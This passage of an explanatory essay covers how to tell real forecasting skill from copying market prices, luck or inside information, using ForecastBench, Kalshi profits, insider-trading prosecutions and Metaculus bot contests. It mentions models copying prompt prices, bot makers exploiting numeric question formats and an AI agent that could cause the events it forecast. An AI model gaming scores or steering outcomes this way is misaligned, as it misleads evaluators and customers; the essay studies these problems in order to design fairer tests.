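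This protection disappears if the forecaster can see a miscalibrated rival's numbers before giving his own. *Calibeating* analyses a game in which one forecaster speaks second and sorts the questions at least as finely as the first, while keeping his own forecasts calibrated. Suppose the first forecaster is like Carl from the earlier example, who said 100% or 0% and was right nine times in ten. The second can notice this without knowing anything about the subject, and say 90% when the first says 100% and 10% when the first says 0%. In the long run he scores 0.09, which beats Carl's 0.10.

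## Telling judgement from a copied market price

Anyone who forecasts elections, wars or interest rates can first check the prices on prediction markets. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a chance of about 80%. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and their prices are usually accurate. A person or an AI system that copies those prices will therefore get a good Brier score without knowing anything about the events.

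### Scoring a forecaster against the price

Suppose that a contract costs 80 cents and the true chance of the event is 85%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 50%, ignoring the market | 0.2500 |
| 80%, copied from the market | 0.1300 |
| 85%, the true chance | 0.1275 |

The forecaster who knows the true chance beats the one who says 50% by 0.1225, but he could have gained 0.12 of that by copying the price. His own judgement adds the remaining 0.0025, which is the square of the five-point gap between his forecast and the price. An examiner can measure this contribution by subtracting the forecaster's squared error from the price's squared error on each question and averaging the differences.

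A contribution this small is hard to detect. He gains 0.0175 on the price each time the event happens and loses 0.0825 each time it doesn't. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.0357, about fourteen times the average gain. By the formula for the length of a test, he needs (2.8 × 0.0357 / 0.0025)², or about 1,600 such questions, to have an 80% chance of showing a significant lead. He would need about 280 questions if the true chance were 90%, and about 11,600 if it were 82%. These figures assume he knows better than the market on every question. If he disagrees with it on only one question in ten, he needs ten times as many.

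### What copying earns on ForecastBench

Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Some of these sites collect forecasts instead of bets, but the benchmark treats their crowd forecasts as market prices too.

According to *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the organisers choose the questions ten days before forecasts are due and record each question's price that day as its "freeze value". They publish the questions on the due date, and teams have 24 hours to reply. According to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds), teams may use any method and give their models any information they like. They can therefore look up the current price, in addition to the ten-day-old one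 that comes with the question.

The benchmark measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the price on the due date. It subtracts this from the entrant's squared error and averages the results, so an entrant who submitted the due-date prices would get zero. For the public leaderboard, it adds back the average difficulty of all market questions and converts the total to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100 in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Someone who always says 50% scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

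Dominus used these rules to calculate the score from copying market prices. In August 2026 the average difficulty was 0.0769, so the due-date prices would have scored (1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3. The freeze values were less accurate by 0.0076, so copying them would have scored 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
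| The same models, with the freeze value | 68.1 |
| Copying the freeze value | 70.9 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The price gains 0.0076 over ten days, three times the forecaster's contribution in the first example. So an entrant who only looked up the latest price would beat the freeze value by more than someone who knew better than the market by five points. A fair test compares entrants with the latest price they could have seen. The institute that runs ForecastBench gave Dominus the same reason for using the due-date price on this leaderboard, where entrants have tools.

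The score for copying also changes as more questions resolve. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.3 in April 2026, four points more than in August. Over the same months the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. It fell because the average difficulty of the questions had risen, which lowered everyone's index. An index value therefore means little without the score for copying on the same date.

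### Models with and without the price

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, still ranked first among models on market questions after newer models had joined the comparison. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. It gave exactly the market's number on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market's.

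A high correlation alone doesn't prove copying. If prices vary across questions with a standard deviation of 35 points, a forecaster who typically differs from them by ten points still has a correlation of 0.96. At a correlation of 0.994, the typical difference is less than four points. The exact matches are harder to explain without copying, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that several models were copying.

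ForecastBench also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value and once without. Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs. The models did better with the price in 29 of the runs, and the median improvement was 15.7 index points. Without the price, they were barely better than someone who always says 50%. Even with it, they scored lower than they would have by submitting the price unchanged.

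The benchmark's first results already showed the effect. Karger and colleagues reported that, with the same instructions, adding the freeze values improved the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. On questions about statistical series, which have no market price, it scored 0.138 either way.

Copying can also hide progress, because models that copy the market price get about the same score whatever their ability. The best Brier score on market questions improved by 0.015 a year among models that saw the price and by 0.036 a year among those that did not.

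### 527 entries against the market

Dominus tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. The two that came closest were Cassi, which led the market price by an average of 0.0220 in Brier score (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403), and the superforecaster median, which led by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354).

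Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't rely on the author's reputation, but he used public data and published his code. The benchmark's own publications confirm that the freeze values are ten days old, that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions, and that the index follows the formula above. He bases his claim about the use of the due-date price on the benchmark's code and the institute's reply to him.

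Dominus's headline claim is that 442 entries scored worse than the price they were handed, the freeze value. But the scores he tested measure the distance from the due-date price, which the benchmark gave to nobody. An entrant who copied every freeze value would trail the due-date price by about 0.0076 and, over enough questions, would count as significantly worse. Dominus also made a simpler count on the published leaderboard, which has fewer entries. Of its 273 entries, 204 scored no better than copying the freeze value, and 239 scored no better than copying the due-date price. He didn't test this count for significance, but it supports his main point that most entries add nothing to the price.

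The superforecasters' result rests on only 57 questions, too few to conclude that nobody can beat the market. Judging from the width of their interval, a study would need about 110 questions to have an 80% chance of finding a true lead of 0.0173 significant, even in a single test.

Dominus lists nine limits to his analysis, including that a forecast close to the market price doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it. One anonymous entry had 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the due-date price. This doesn't prove that it copied the price, because outside teams don't publish their prompts and many questions were so nearly settled that competent forecasters would agree anyway. The paired runs cover only the benchmark's own models, so they don't show how much Cassi depends on the price. An earlier Cassi entry was called "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which may mean that it adjusted its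 forecasts towards the crowd's.

The scores for copying also assume a typical mix of questions. The average forecaster compares best with the market when the price is near 50%, so an entrant with many such questions has an advantage. Dominus checked whether this explained the superforecasters' lead and found that their mix had hurt them slightly, by 0.0006. The superforecasters had also seen the freeze values, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

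### What a forecast adds to the price

Subtracting the price's score from everyone else's shows who beat the market, but it doesn't stop copiers from ranking highly. If all entrants answer the same questions, the subtraction changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) illustrates this with the July 2024 round of ForecastBench. All 130 combinations of model and prompt did worse than the price, and 14 of the top 15 had seen the price.

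A forecaster can also score worse than the market and still know something that traders don't. Suppose the market price is off from the true chance by ten percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and a forecaster working independently is off by fifteen, also in either direction. These errors add 0.0100 to the price's expected Brier score and 0.0225 to the forecaster's. If the two numbers are averaged, the errors partly cancel and add only 0.0081, so the average scores better than the price alone. Averaging the price with a copy of itself changes nothing, so an examiner can test for independent knowledge by checking whether combining the forecast with the price improves the score.

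Alur, Stadie and colleagues found such an improvement in *AIA Forecaster* (2025). On questions from heavily traded markets, their system did worse than the market consensus, but a combination of the two did better than the consensus alone. The examiner has to fix the weights in the combination before knowing the outcomes. Someone who picks them afterwards can always do at least as well as the price, because giving the forecaster no weight leaves just the price.

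Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems and self-published its paper, made a similar comparison over 25 rounds. For each entry, it fitted one formula that predicts the outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The second formula always fits the known outcomes at least as well as the first, even if the forecasts are worthless. With *N* questions, a worthless forecast improves the average log score by about 1/(2*N*), so Vaticinus subtracted that amount.

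For the benchmark's own models, the correction reduced the average gain from 0.0046 to 0.0012. A gain of 0.0012 means the forecasts raised the probability of what happened by about a tenth of a percent of its value, for example from 50% to 50.06%. Models from 2026 added no more than those from 2024. The corrected gain for 23 superforecasters in the July 2024 round was 0.091, which would raise 50% to nearly 55%. Systems from outside teams, some of which search the web, gained 0.0040, but almost all of that came from a single round.

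The comparison probably exaggerates the superforecasters' advantage in judgement. They worked on the questions for nine days, according to Karger and colleagues, and could use news that appeared after the organisers recorded the freeze values. Many of the models had no access to news. On the superforecasters' questions, Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the market and 0.087 for the superforecaster median, a lead of 0.044. Dominus measured a lead of only 0.017 on almost the same questions, using the due-date price. If Vaticinus used the freeze value, as it appears to have done, more than half of the superforecasters' lead disappears once the market price reflects the same ten days of news.

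### Forecasting the Federal Reserve

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes the comparison, though the company sells the superforecasters' work. The newspaper ran the AI on past meetings from November 2024 onwards and took precautions against leakage from the AI's training data.

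The AI did as well as the market but no better. In its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed its starting points as Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which converts interest-rate futures prices into probabilities. The Financial Times concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". A model's explanation doesn't always reliably describe how it reached its forecast, but a system that started from the market's probability and stayed close to it would perform about as well as the market.

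In September 2025 the superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. The Fed cut rates. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on this question was 0.0064 better than the market's. Had the Fed not cut, their score would have been 0.154 worse, enough to cancel 24 such gains.

The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the comparison covered about fourteen decisions. That is far too few to show that the AI is as good as the market, or that the superforecasters are better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarises an earlier Financial Times analysis, which found the superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. Those two years had only sixteen scheduled meetings, and repeated forecasts of the same meeting aren't independent.

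### Keeping the price out of the test

An examiner can withhold the market price. ForecastBench does this on its Baseline leaderboard, where models get neither market prices nor tools, though the institute plans to retire that leaderboard, according to Dominus. But many of the systems people want to test search the web and can find the price themselves, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge. News articles also quote the odds. The examiner could instead supply a saved collection of news with market pages and quoted odds removed, but would probably miss some.

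Forecasters can't copy a market price when a question has no market. ForecastBench generates half of its questions from statistical series. One is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30 days than its average over the past year. A forecaster can still copy the latest figure or extend a trend, so the examiner has to compare their forecasts with the results of those simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute says that language models may have an advantage on such questions, because much of the work is looking up data and working out how often similar things have happened. Good Judgment would rather take questions from public and private decision makers. It complains that some of the benchmark's market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need only a sports database.

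An examiner can also make questions that have no market price by combining ones that do. Suppose the market gives a 60% chance to a record high in share prices this year and a 30% chance to a recession. Multiplying them gives an 18% chance of both, but a recession makes a record high less likely, and the forecaster has to judge how much less. Karger and colleagues found that models were significantly worse at combined questions. On a set that included them, the best model had a Brier score of 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076, even though the researchers had calculated the superforecasters' combined forecasts by multiplying their separate ones.

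Conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, seldom have a market either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them in a test about a year earlier. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions, so the lack of a price to copy may not have been the reason.

If a question will have a market later, the examiner can collect sealed forecasts before trading begins, so that neither the forecaster nor the traders can copy the other. Suppose half of the events have a true chance of 85% and half have 15%, and the forecaster says 80% and 20% before any market exists. He beats someone who says 50% to everything by 0.12 per question, and about 25 questions are enough to show it. If he had given the same numbers after the market opened at 80% and 20%, the examiner could not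 have distinguished him from a copier with any number of questions.

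## Inside information and betting profits

A forecaster who copies the market price can earn a good Brier score, but he can't make money that way, because he values every contract at its price. To profit, he has to disagree with the price and be right, and other traders have to lose what he wins. Winnings therefore seem like stronger proof of ability than a place on a leaderboard. They can be strong evidence against luck, but they show little about how the winner got his knowledge.

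### Betting as a test for luck

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposes testing probabilities by betting against them. In one of his examples, a sceptic tests a weather forecaster by starting with $1 and betting each day at the odds implied by that day's forecast, never risking more than he has accumulated. If he has $1,000 after a year or two, Shafer considers this convincing evidence against the forecaster. A trader on a prediction market tests the forecasts implied by the market's prices in the same way.

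The strength of the evidence is the factor by which the trader multiplies his stake. If the odds are fair, his chance of ever multiplying it by *K* is at most 1/*K* (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose he starts with $1 and stops as soon as he has *K* dollars. Every bet is fair, so he ends with $1 on average. If he reaches *K* dollars with probability *p*, those cases add *pK* to the average, and the others can't subtract anything because he never goes into debt. So *pK* is at most 1, and *p* is at most 1/*K*. Trading fees only lower his chances.

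The limit applies to the highest balance he ever reaches, so he can't get round it by choosing when to announce his success, as he could with an ordinary significance test.

The factor is also a likelihood ratio. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 75% chance. He spends three quarters of his money on "yes" contracts and the rest on "no" contracts at 40 cents. If the event happens, his money is multiplied by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25, and if it doesn't, by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625. Either way, the factor is his probability for what happened divided by the market's. Shafer shows that any bet can be interpreted this way, even if the bettor had no probabilities in mind. If 75% is the right probability, about 220 such bets in a row would typically multiply the trader's money by more than 50,000. Someone who agrees with the market splits his money 60 to 40 and ends with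 what he started with.

Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, replied that Shafer's approach needed real examples in which the assumptions behind the test are uncertain. Prediction markets provide many such examples. A large factor shows that the prices were not fair to this trader, but that can happen in many ways. For example, if "yes" costs 55 cents on one exchange and "no" costs 42 cents on another, he can buy both for 97 cents and be guaranteed a dollar without having any opinion about the event.

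Traders can also profit by reading a contract's rules more carefully than others do. Mint's *Who is Luana Lopes Lara*, a profile of Kalshi's co-founder, describes a market on whether Ali Khamenei would be ousted as Iran's Supreme Leader. When he was killed in a bombing, Kalshi froze the market instead of paying "yes", because his death made the contract invalid. A trader could have predicted his death and still misjudged the contract. Kalshi later refunded $2.2 million in fees and net losses.

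### From $35 to $1.94 million

Hürriyet Daily News identifies the founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi as Theo Summer of the forecasting company Preseen. Hindustan Times puts the total at $1.94 million and calls the return the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. The money grew about 55,000-fold in seven months, doubling about once every two weeks.

If someone had singled out the account before it grew, this would be strong evidence against luck. Even if a skilled AI would succeed only one time in ten, the likelihood ratio would be at least 0.1 × 55,000, or 5,500.

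But the public heard of the account only because it had succeeded. Among a million accounts with no edge, up to 18 could be expected to reach this factor by luck. Kalshi's customers have created more than 30 million accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Becomes $40 Billion Company With New Funding Round* (2026), which raises the limit to about 540. The true number would be much lower, because only customers who kept staking most of their winnings could get there, not those who bet $20 on football every week. But if one account in a hundred bet that aggressively, luck could still produce about five such results, so the account's sixth place in Kalshi's history doesn't rule out luck.

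The factor also depends on what counts as the stake. Shafer imagines a scientist who tests twenty chemicals and finds an effect significant at the 5% level only with the last. If she had bet $1 on each, she would have staked $20 in total and got $20 back from the last bet, for a factor of 1. Similarly, if a trader loses 99 deposits of $35 before the hundredth grows to $1.94 million, his stake is $3,500 and his factor is about 550.

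The press reports list neither Summer's deposits nor his trades. The ranking suggests that someone compared his account with others on Kalshi, but Hindustan Times doesn't say who. The rest of the story relies on Summer's word. How much of the work the AI did is also unclear. Astral Codex Ten credits "his AI", while Hürriyet Daily News says that Summer "used AI tools". If he chose which of the AI's suggestions to follow, the profit is evidence of what he and the AI can do together. Preseen's bot also beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse, a contest on financial questions, and that result doesn't depend on its founder's word.

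The shortage of easy money on Kalshi explains why Summer couldn't multiply his $2 million again, but it is a weaker reason for not starting again with $35, because he could multiply a small account by winning very little of the market's money. If he opened a new $35 account while an examiner watched and it reached $35,000, the chance of doing that by luck alone would be at most 1 in 1,000, with no need to correct for the millions of other accounts. If competition from other bots has made that too hard, he could aim for $3,500, which he would have at most a 1% chance of reaching by luck alone.

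Shafer's test also works with play money, as long as the bettor declares each bet before the outcome. The examiner could give the AI an imaginary $35 to bet at the prices on the screen, and its bets would never use up the offers at those prices.

FutureSearch's profits are much weaker evidence. According to Hindustan Times, the company's $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and early September 2026. Under Ville's inequality, a bettor without an edge could have up to a 94% chance of being ahead by that much at some point. The actual chance depends on how he bets, which can't be inferred from the percentage gain alone. With ten even-money bets of $10,000 each, he would finish at least $6,000 ahead 38% of the time, but with a thousand independent even-money bets of $100 each, he would do so only 3% of the time.

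The company has also claimed to beat the stock market by 25%. Its founder told Astral Codex Ten that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket, another large prediction market, by similar margins. The blog's author believed this but acknowledged that it could be luck.

People have also won such sums. Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026). Nearly half of it, $927,769, came from correctly predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. Nobody can calculate the factor by which he multiplied his money without knowing how much he staked, and because so much of the total came from one event, it is weak evidence of how well he predicts other events.

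### Traders accused of knowing the answer

A profit too large for luck could still come from inside information. Suppose someone with $35 receives five inside tips about events that the market prices at 10 cents, and he stakes all his money on each in turn. If he can buy enough contracts at that price, he ends up with $3.5 million. None of the reports suggests that Summer used inside information, but American prosecutors brought two cases in 2026 against traders who allegedly knew the answers to the questions they bet on.

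In April prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped plan the American raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026), the indictment alleges that he began working on the operation around 8 December 2025. Between 27 December and the night before the raid on 3 January, he allegedly placed 13 bets on Polymarket worth $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881. The bets were on outcomes such as Maduro's removal from power and the presence of American forces in Venezuela.

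The charges were believed to be the Justice Department's first for insider trading on a prediction market (Weber, *US soldier in Maduro raid accused of betting on ouster*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these markets, also sued Van Dyke. He pleaded not guilty to the charges. In October a judge ruled that he must face them and that a trial must decide whether his bets broke commodities law (Keely, 2026, *Soldier Can't Slip Charges Over Maduro Raid Polymarket Bet*). She set the trial for 7 December.

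Prosecutors expect Van Dyke to argue that such trading was "common" among military personnel, according to The Straits Times' *Soldier claims military bets on secrets is common, US says*. If other soldiers did bet on the raid, their trades would have pushed up the price, and a forecaster who copied that price would have unknowingly benefited from the secret.

The other defendant is Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer. CryptoPotato's *Google Engineer Accused of Turning Secret Search Data Into a $1.2M Polymarket* summarises the complaint. Prosecutors say he used confidential data on the year's most popular searches to bet in at least 23 Polymarket markets between October and December 2025. On 27 November he allegedly saw that the musician d4vd had overtaken Kendrick Lamar as the top trending person. About three hours later, his account bet on d4vd, whose odds were then close to zero.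 The account risked about $2.75 million in total and made about $1.2 million. He is charged with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

The table applies Ville's inequality to the reported sums in all four cases.

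| Trader | Stake | Stake plus profit | Factor | Chance by luck, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | $35 | $1.94 million | 55,000 | 0.002% |
| Van Dyke (alleged) | $33,034 | $442,915 | 13.4 | 7% |
| Spagnuolo (alleged) | $2.75 million | $3.95 million | 1.44 | 70% |
| FutureSearch | $100,000 | $106,000 | 1.06 | 94% |

By this measure, the two men accused of knowing the answers have unremarkable results. Spagnuolo's factor may be too low, because the $2.75 million could include money he won back and bet again. But even a trader who is certain of an outcome can only double his money on a contract that costs 50 cents, so the size of a profit can't show whether a trader had inside information. The prosecutors' case depends on what the two men could see at work and when they placed their bets.

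The exchanges and the regulator responded to such cases. After Van Dyke's arrest, Polymarket said it was increasing its internal monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026). By August it had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to the headline of Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). On 4 December the CFTC approved a rule that will limit contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and gaming, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). The rule takes effect after 60 days.

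### Four advantages that are not judgement

An AI company can learn confidential information in ways that an ordinary trader can't. Forecasting startups sell to hedge funds and large companies, and some have worked for governments. If a customer asks how regulators would react to a merger it hasn't announced, the startup learns about the merger from the question. A company that develops AI models also knows its own release dates, so a question about its next model is useless for testing its forecasting system.

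Paid data is a legitimate advantage, and a customer who only wants accurate forecasts has no reason to object to it. According to Hindustan Times, the British startup Mantic gives its AI obscure, paywalled datasets that publicly available models can't easily use. If Mantic's bot beats another company's, the advantage may therefore come from the data rather than the AI's reasoning. An examiner can check by running the bot without the data or by giving its rival the same data.

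Speed can produce a profit even when the trader's forecasts are no better than anyone else's. Suppose news raises an event's chance from 60% to 80%. A bot that reads it within seconds can still buy at 60 cents and gain 20 cents per contract on average. An hour later the price is 80 cents, and a person who makes the same forecast gains nothing. Astral Codex Ten considers speed one of the main reasons why bots make so much money without clearly forecasting better than the best people. A person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out a bet, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, whereas a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

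To measure the effect of speed, an examiner can recalculate the profit on each bet using the price an hour later. If the profit disappears, speed probably explains most of it. This check can somewhat understate the bot's forecasting skill, because the price may have moved when other traders came to share the bot's correct opinion or when the bot's own purchases pushed it up.

Bettors who can control an outcome can profit without any skill at forecasting. In April 2026 Kalshi suspended three political candidates who had traded on their own elections, issuing fines and five-year bans under a rule against trading by people with direct influence over an event. Two of them had bet less than $100 each, according to CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket*. A candidate can make sure that he loses by withdrawing. Other bettors try to influence what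 the public learns. Astral Codex Ten mentions people who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have made the bettors lose.

A hash commitment doesn't help here, because the claimant may have sealed the forecast and then caused the event. Secrecy makes this easier, because nobody else knows which outcome the claimant needs. The risk is greater if the claimant is an AI agent that can send emails and publish articles. If it forecasts that a petition will reach 10,000 signatures, it could spend the following week collecting them.

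### Testing without the advantages

A secret helps less on a test whose questions come from many unrelated fields. One set of search data could have answered all 23 of Spagnuolo's markets, so they may not be 23 separate successes. Suppose a test has fifty questions, each about an event with an 80% chance of happening. A market that prices them correctly has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while an insider who knows an answer scores 0 on that question. If he knows all fifty answers, he beats the market by an average of 0.16 per question. If the questions cover 25 fields and he knows only the two answers in his own, his average lead falls to 0.0064.

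Even that is more than twice the 0.0025 that an honest forecaster gains from correctly judging that the market is five points off. The examiner should therefore also recalculate the lead with each field left out in turn. An insider's lead disappears when his field is left out, but a lead based on general judgement should mostly remain.

This matters for market profits because a trader can make all his money in one field. Sports made up about 80% of Kalshi's recent trading volume, according to Mint. But a broad test is unfair to an honest specialist, who may forecast interest rates better than the market but know nothing about elections. If he claims skill only in forecasting interest rates, the examiner has to rely on other safeguards.

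An insider's greatest freedom on a market is to bet only when he knows the answer, and he loses it when an examiner chooses the questions. Suppose an insider knows the outcomes of three of an exchange's 1,000 open markets. If he chooses his own bets, he bets on those three and wins every time. If the examiner draws fifty markets at random and requires a forecast on each, the chance that the draw includes none of those three is 86%. The examiner should also set a short deadline, so that the claimant doesn't have time to find people who know the answers.

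Excluding events that the claimant can know about or influence requires a list of his employers, customers, investors and data suppliers. Kalshi has begun to ask people in some sensitive markets about their jobs and set up a channel for whistleblowers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026). Both the list and Kalshi's questions depend on honest answers. Van Dyke had signed nondisclosure agreements, and the tool that Spagnuolo allegedly used had a banner reading "Google Confidential".

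Events that nobody can yet know or control, such as next month's rainfall in Kenya or the number of large earthquakes next year, are safer choices. By contrast, people had been planning the raid for weeks when Van Dyke allegedly placed his first bet, and Google already held most of the year's search data in October. But questions about rainfall or earthquakes mainly test a forecaster's use of statistics, while many customers want to know what governments and companies will decide, and those decisions always have insiders.

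A full account history helps an examiner judge profits that a trader has already made. It should list every deposit, withdrawal and trade, with times and prices, for all the claimant's accounts on every exchange. The examiner can then see how much of the growth came from a few bets. Suppose 220 bets like the ones at 60 cents multiplied the money by 55,000, and the five best each multiplied it by 1.25. Removing those five divides the total growth by about 3, which leaves a factor of 18,000. If the fortune came from five tips at 10 cents instead, removing them leaves only the original $35.

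The history can also be much stronger evidence against luck than the final balance. Suppose an account made 6,000 unrelated bets at 80 cents and won 85% of them. At fair prices it would have won about 80%, with a standard error of half a percentage point. The surplus is almost ten standard errors, which is too large for luck to plausibly explain, even among 30 million accounts. The account might still have grown only modestly, because it could place only a small bet in each market.

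A claimant could leave out an account that lost money, so the examiner needs the exchange to confirm that the history is complete. The CFTC published new reporting requirements on 23 November 2026, with a guidebook on information that identifies traders, according to The National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). Some of the requirements take effect no earlier than July 2027. The exchanges will send these reports to the regulator, so an outside examiner would still need the claimant's permission to get his records from Kalshi.

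## Live contests between AI systems and top human forecasters

A forecasting contest avoids several of the problems with using trading profits as evidence. An examiner picks the questions, so a claimant can't choose only those he has inside information about. People also make forecasts, so the AI's score can be compared with theirs. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems forecast as well as the best people comes from three contests, which differ in who the human forecasters are and whether they answer the same questions as the AI.

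| | Metaculus bot tournament | Metaculus Cup | ForecastBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human side | Ten selected Pro Forecasters | Anyone who enters | Superforecasters, in July 2024 |
| Questions | About 100 shared with the Pros each season | About 50 each season | 500 in each fortnightly round |
| Same questions for people and AI | Yes | Yes | No |

### Bots against hidden professionals

Metaculus holds a tournament for AI forecasters three times a year. In spring 2026 it opened a question every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Others required a number, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or were multiple choice.

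Ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the 297 questions. They did so in a private tournament, so the bots couldn't copy their forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and the bots had the last hour and a half of that time, so both sides could use about the same news. Metaculus combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots with the best results on other questions.

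| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the p-value Wilson reports. On this scale, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% less.

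The first four seasons show no clear trend. All four intervals include −15, so the bots could have been about 15 points behind the whole time, as Metaculus points out. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the gap shrank by almost 19 points, or about four standard errors, which is too much to plausibly be luck. Metaculus gives no comparison with the Pros for autumn 2025, so these figures don't show whether the bots caught up gradually or all at once.

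The improvement probably comes partly from better models and partly from better harnesses, the software that gives a model prompts and tools and runs it repeatedly. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, most of which search the news, give a model the same standard prompt five times and combine the answers. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, and another came second the following quarter. In spring 2026 the best of them came 18th, because other people's bots had started to forecast much better with similar models.

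The Pros looked clearly better as individuals. In spring 2026, the best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth in the combined ranking, behind nine of the ten Pros. In the summer, the Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten, Wilson reports. These results are consistent with a near-tie between the teams, because taking the median of a team's forecasts removes errors that its members don't share. In the spring, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while the ten bots together trailed by 1.25.

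The Pros may have gained less from the median because they had already pooled some of their knowledge, since they could read each other's forecasts and discuss the questions in comments. Their individual rankings are also less impressive than they seem, because each Pro had nine expert colleagues to consult. The ranking is by total points, which penalises bots that missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut came 15th, although it averaged 23.2 points on the 71 questions it answered, a higher average than six of the Pros. That average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35.

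The result also depends on which bots are in the team. When Metaculus combined all 274 bots from the summer tournament, they trailed the Pros by 12 points. The claim that bots match the Pros therefore applies to a small selected group, and a customer who picks an AI forecaster at random shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

In the spring, the bots trailed by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on numeric ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into this, because there were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones. Numeric questions can also give bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill. If the answer must be a whole number, such as Airbus's deliveries in a month, a bot can put all its probability in narrow spikes on the whole numbers, while a person has to draw the curve by hand. Some bot makers had done this to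 raise their scores. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it finds them, but any it missed would have favoured the bots.

### The Metaculus Cup

The seasonal Cup is open to everyone. Entrants can revise their forecasts until a question closes, and those whose forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest earn the most points. An AI system came eighth in summer 2025. Mantic's system came fourth that autumn, and Preseen's came third in spring 2026, behind two people.

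AI systems then took first and second place in the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. People came third and fourth, and FutureSearch's system came fifth. During the contest, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he estimates was less than 150 hours. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total, which suggests that much of the bots' ability comes from the commercial models they run on, which are available to anyone. His bot was also leading Metaculus's AI-only tournament at the time, which makes it less likely that he won the Cup by luck.

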